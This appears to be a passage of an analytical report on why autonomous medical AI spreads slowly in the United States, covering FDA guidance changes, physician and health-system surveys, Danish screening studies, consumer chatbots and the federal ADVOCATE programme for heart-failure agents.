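The AI eye test for diabetic damage has had FDA authorisation, a permanent billing code and payment from Medicare, which is almost everything that other autonomous AI lacks. Yet Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye tests in American insurance data from 2018 to mid-2023, although about 38 million Americans have diabetes. The data did not cover every patient, and use has probably grown since, but authorisation and payment clearly did not lead to rapid adoption. A clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it, get the results into its records and see enough diabetic patients for the fees to cover the cost.

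Medicine is slow to adopt most things. *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters* (Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues, 2026) repeats an often-quoted estimate that research evidence takes an average of 17 years to become routine practice. Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues describe delays in adopting programmes to help people stop smoking, which threatened no physician's income. They attribute delays in adopting imaging AI to complicated workflows, specialised equipment, uncertainty about regulation and users' habits. They add that most studies of the technology never get beyond an early demonstration or a test on old images.

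But the 17-year average is a poor guide to how quickly physicians adopt software that needs no new equipment. The share of physicians using AI summaries of research rose from 13% to 39% in about two years. Some of these tools are free, and a physician can try one between patients without needing approval.

How long a state's licensing law delays medical AI depends on the other barriers. Suppose a company's autonomous AI needs two years to get FDA clearance, insurers take another three years to start paying for it, and the state needs four years to change its law. The company can lobby the state while it waits for the FDA and insurers, so patients get the AI after five years, the same as if the state had no licensing rule. If insurers took only one year, the AI would be cleared and covered after three years, and the licensing rule would delay it by another year.

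These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. The Utah trial is the closest thing to a test, but physicians were still approving every renewal seven months after it began.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on software that advises clinicians. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had complained that the old version added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency made two main changes:

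- Software may now give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Under the 2022 guidance, it generally had to offer several to stay exempt. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out.
- Software no longer becomes a device just because it supports an urgent decision. National Law Review (2026) notes that the FDA had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier.

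A company could therefore sell, without FDA review, a program that reads an emergency patient's notes and recommends the one suitable drug, if the physician can check the reasoning. The changes don't help software that advises patients, acts alone or analyses images. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress itself excluded image analysis.

The FDA has still not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The agency may be blocking such devices, or few companies may have applied. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most companies are keeping to administrative tools and other uses that the FDA does not regulate until the agency clarifies what it wants. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Uncertainty about the rules can therefore delay a product before its maker applies to the FDA. A few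 companies have gone ahead, and the agency has given "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers, to two generative tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports.

The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, might eventually give companies the clarity they want. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It also suggests that developers of general-purpose models could file confidential information with the FDA, which the agency could consult when another company builds a device on their model. Monitoring might have to cover the general model as well as the device, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026). But the discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and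 it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

Software for patients may face stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less likely to recognise a mistake (Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). This is Arrow's argument, made by a federal agency instead of the profession. Even if states abolished their practice acts, an AI doctor would still have to satisfy the FDA.

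### What people say is stopping them

In the AMA's survey, 88% of physicians said proof of safety and effectiveness would be important in getting them to adopt AI, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. They also wanted AI that works smoothly with their record systems and malpractice insurance that covers its use. They ranked clear liability rules first among possible regulations.

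These answers are probably sincere, but physicians are unlikely to tell their own association that they want to protect their fees. The published results also don't separate work that physicians bill for from work they do unpaid. When 70% said AI could affect their wellbeing by taking over or reducing some clinical tasks, they may have been thinking of the messages they answer in the evening rather than the visits they bill for.

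General distrust of AI is not a strong explanation, since more than three-quarters of the physicians used AI at least weekly outside work. Their worries also depended partly on who supplied the tools. When the tools came from outside their institution, 71% were concerned about patients' privacy, compared with 42% when the tools came from their own institution.

Health systems have different interests, because they could save money if AI replaced some of their physicians' work. In Poon and colleagues' survey, 77% of them named immature AI tools as a barrier, 47% named financial concerns and 40% named uncertainty about regulation. Their complaint about immature tools is more convincing because they would gain from good ones. But the survey is two years old, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

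*Prepared or Unprepared?* (Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 761 Nigerian health workers, about a third of them physicians, in which 61% named fear of losing jobs to AI as a barrier. More named lack of training (85%) and poor infrastructure such as unreliable electricity (71%), and fewer named unclear regulation (41%). Workers who feared replacement trusted AI less but were hardly less willing to adopt it. The survey recruited partly through social media and professional networks, so it probably reached people who already knew about AI. Still, where electricity is unreliable, removing a licensing rule would not do much to speed up adoption.

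Access to AI does not guarantee that professionals will use it. One clinician told Yu and Talwalkar that doctors are used to discussing hard cases with colleagues, whereas many AI tools give only a recommendation. Chatbots suit doctors better because doctors can ask them follow-up questions. Companies can remove this design barrier without permission from a medical board.

### Salaried doctors in Denmark

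If fees were the main obstacle, Denmark, with its salaried hospital doctors, should have moved much faster than the United States.

In late 2021 the Copenhagen region began using AI in breast screening to identify mammograms that were probably normal, so that one radiologist could read them instead of two. Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues compared results before and after the change and found that the reading workload fell by about a third while radiologists detected slightly more cancers. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the same change would do little to reduce the workload in the United States, where one reader is the norm.

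Fooken and colleagues cite a Danish study that comes closer to true autonomy, in which Louis Plesner and colleagues ran a program on old chest X-rays from 1,529 patients. At a setting cautious enough to miss only ten of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, the program could have cleared 120 X-rays, or 8% of the total, by itself. A hospital that trusted it completely would still have needed radiologists for the other 92%. If AI were no better than this, radiologists' incomes would have been fairly safe under any payment system.

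Denmark differs from the United States in liability and regulation as well as pay. Like Sweden, it compensates injured patients without requiring proof of fault. By 2022, European rules had allowed a company to market autonomous software for normal chest X-rays. If Danish hospitals adopt such software before American ones do, any of these three differences could be the reason.

A comparison within California would be more informative, because physicians there work under the same practice act, malpractice law and FDA rules but are paid differently. Those at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system that is also an insurer, mostly earn salaries, while many others earn fees. If Kaiser's radiologists accepted autonomous AI reading of scans years before fee-paid radiologists did, the difference in payment would be the most likely explanation. However, Kaiser also keeps the savings when care gets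 cheaper, so pressure from its managers could explain part of the gap.

### Ways around the profession

Consumer chatbots have avoided physicians' control more successfully than any other medical AI. Their makers generally present them as sources of information and tell users to see a doctor. This helps keep the chatbots outside medical device rules and makes it harder for a medical board to argue that they practise medicine. Some doctors think chatbots already break licensing laws, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

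The AMA wants Congress to close this route. Aguilar (2026), in *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI*, reports that the group asked for the FDA to classify products by what they do as well as how companies market them. Individual physicians are more permissive. In the AMA's survey, 68% wanted patients to use AI at least sometimes for questions about medicines and side effects, but nearly half would never or rarely want them to use it to interpret a scan or a pathology result.

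People with easy access to a chatbot can still fail to get good medical advice from it. In a study published in February 2026, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had about 1,200 volunteers act out medical scenarios in conversations with chatbots. The volunteers identified the right condition only about 34% of the time, no better than people using ordinary methods such as a web search. When the researchers gave the same models the whole scenario directly, the models identified the condition about 95% of the time. The volunteers had left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may ask better questions.

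Some companies check for a licence even though practice acts don't require them to. OpenAI launched a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians in April 2026 and limited it to people with a National Provider Identifier, the number American clinicians use for billing. Its competitors have similar checks. The companies say ordinary people might misinterpret the results. The checks also let the companies show advertisers that their ads reach real clinicians, and may help the companies stay within the FDA's exemption for advice to health professionals.

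State sandboxes such as Utah's offer a second route, but only for the companies and tasks that a state selects. A company can also go abroad. Certuma, an American start-up, worked with Argentina's medical regulator to offer advice and prescriptions through a chatbot. Its founder, Martin Varsavsky, wants it to become the first independent AI physician with FDA approval. Joe Lonsdale, who founded the Cicero Institute, is one of Certuma's main funders, so he has a financial interest in the institute's bill to license AI. The chatbot's use in Argentina could provide evidence that American regulators lack, but only if someone independent tracks the patients' outcomes.

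### The federal programme for heart patients

The Trump administration wants AI to do more of physicians' work. Amy Gleason, who advises the health secretary on AI, became convinced of its value when her daughter gave ChatGPT 16 years of medical records. ChatGPT suggested a different diagnosis from her doctors', which got the daughter into a clinical trial. Gleason said officials are working on a way to regulate independent AI doctors, an effort she compared to the long process of testing self-driving cars. An FDA pilot called TEMPO already lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting the usual authorisation. Its participants include an AI voice agent that provides therapy by telephone.

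The most ambitious project is ADVOCATE, which aims to build AI agents for people with heart disease. They would connect to patients' records, schedule appointments, advise on diet, and write and change prescriptions, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). ARPA-H, the federal agency that runs the project, has budgeted $62.7 million over four years, slightly less than Doctronic has raised from investors in about a year. It has hired several teams:

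- Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are each building an agent for patients with heart failure. Updoc's language model talks to the patient, but a separate set of rules written by clinicians must approve each action.
- Stanford University is building a second AI to supervise the agents. It filters out unusual cases, applies fixed rules and then audits the most doubtful decisions in detail.
- Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their clinics. Kaiser plans to run them first without affecting care, then in randomised trials.

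Outside evaluators from Johns Hopkins will check the results. The companies must apply to the FDA within two years of receiving their contracts, so an application should arrive by the end of 2028. The agency hopes to set a precedent for generative AI in high-risk care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

The ARPA-H project tackles several barriers at once, since it also covers evaluation standards, links between record systems and ways to pay for the agents. ARPA-H did not mention state licensing in its announcement. If the FDA authorises an agent that changes doses by itself, a physician might still have to sign each change in a state like California. A clinician could avoid this by setting limits in advance, as clinicians already do with Tidepool Loop.

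Physicians are on both sides of the debate over autonomous AI. Haider Warraich, who runs ADVOCATE, is a practising cardiologist. The American College of Cardiology told the administration that the country lacks the infrastructure for autonomous AI, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiology groups to Trump administration*. Another society of heart specialists worried that companies would sell patients' data. Better systems could address both objections. The March resolution against licensing AI, submitted to an AMA (2026) section, is harder to satisfy because it also asks for model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care. Such laws would rule out much of what ADVOCATE is meant to do, though one member's resolution is not AMA policy.

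The AMA's chief executive, Whyte, has concentrated on testing. He wrote in a newspaper article about Utah that physicians must be able to trust that a system has been rigorously evaluated before patients depend on it (quoted in Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). In October, groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to make developers responsible for how generative AI devices perform (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Business groups worry more about delay, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports clinician oversight and warns against rules that are misjudged "in either direction" (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

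### What each view predicts

The table sets out what should happen over the next few years if each of the four views is right.

| Type of use | Physicians protect income | Physicians protect patients | AI needs its own licence | Open release works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Support fades if payers cut fees for the time saved | Support continues if the notes are accurate | Spreads without a licence | Free models bring down prices |
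| Advice to clinicians | Welcome while physicians bill for the decision | Spreads after good trials | Hospitals prefer certified models | Hospitals test and adapt their own copies |
| Advice to patients | Societies oppose even accurate chatbots | Societies relax as results improve | Certified chatbots win patients' trust | Users find faults faster than regulators |
| Autonomous diagnosis and prescribing | Opposition grows as AI improves | Opposition shrinks as evidence improves | Stalls until a government certifies it | Succeeds first where patients can check results |

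AI for paperwork will probably spread to nearly every practice whichever view is right, because no board or regulator is blocking it. Patients will also keep consulting chatbots, and if a state bans one product, most of them will switch to another. Autonomous prescribing is likely to remain in small trials until at least 2028, when ADVOCATE's application is due.

A successful trial could help show whether physicians want to approve an AI agent's decisions mainly to protect their income or their patients. Suppose Kaiser finds that heart-failure patients do just as well when the agent changes doses by itself as when a clinician approves each change. Physicians who were mainly worried about safety should then accept checks on a sample of cases. If cardiologists' societies still insisted that clinicians approve every change, and cardiologists paid per service insisted more strongly than salaried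 ones, income would be the better explanation.

A cut in payment for paperwork would help show whether physicians' objections to AI come from concern about safety or about income. If Medicare lowered the fee for a visit because AI had shortened the note-taking, the notes would be no less accurate than before. If physicians then suddenly became concerned about AI scribes, that would be hard to explain except by the lost income.

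Once the FDA has authorised an autonomous agent, comparing its adoption across states should show how much licensing matters. If clinics in states that let the agent act alone adopt it no faster than clinics elsewhere, cost, records or distrust must be holding it back. If they adopt it much faster, critics of the practice acts will have their best evidence yet. Supporters of a licence for AI should check whether hospitals and insurers in those states wait for an official certificate before trusting the agent.

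Open release is the hardest to test because nobody counts the people who run a medical model at home or the injuries that result. Advocates could start a public register of faults and injuries, as a manufacturer would have to. A good record over several years, among people less wealthy and less expert than Loop users, would be much stronger evidence for open release than the insulin systems are.
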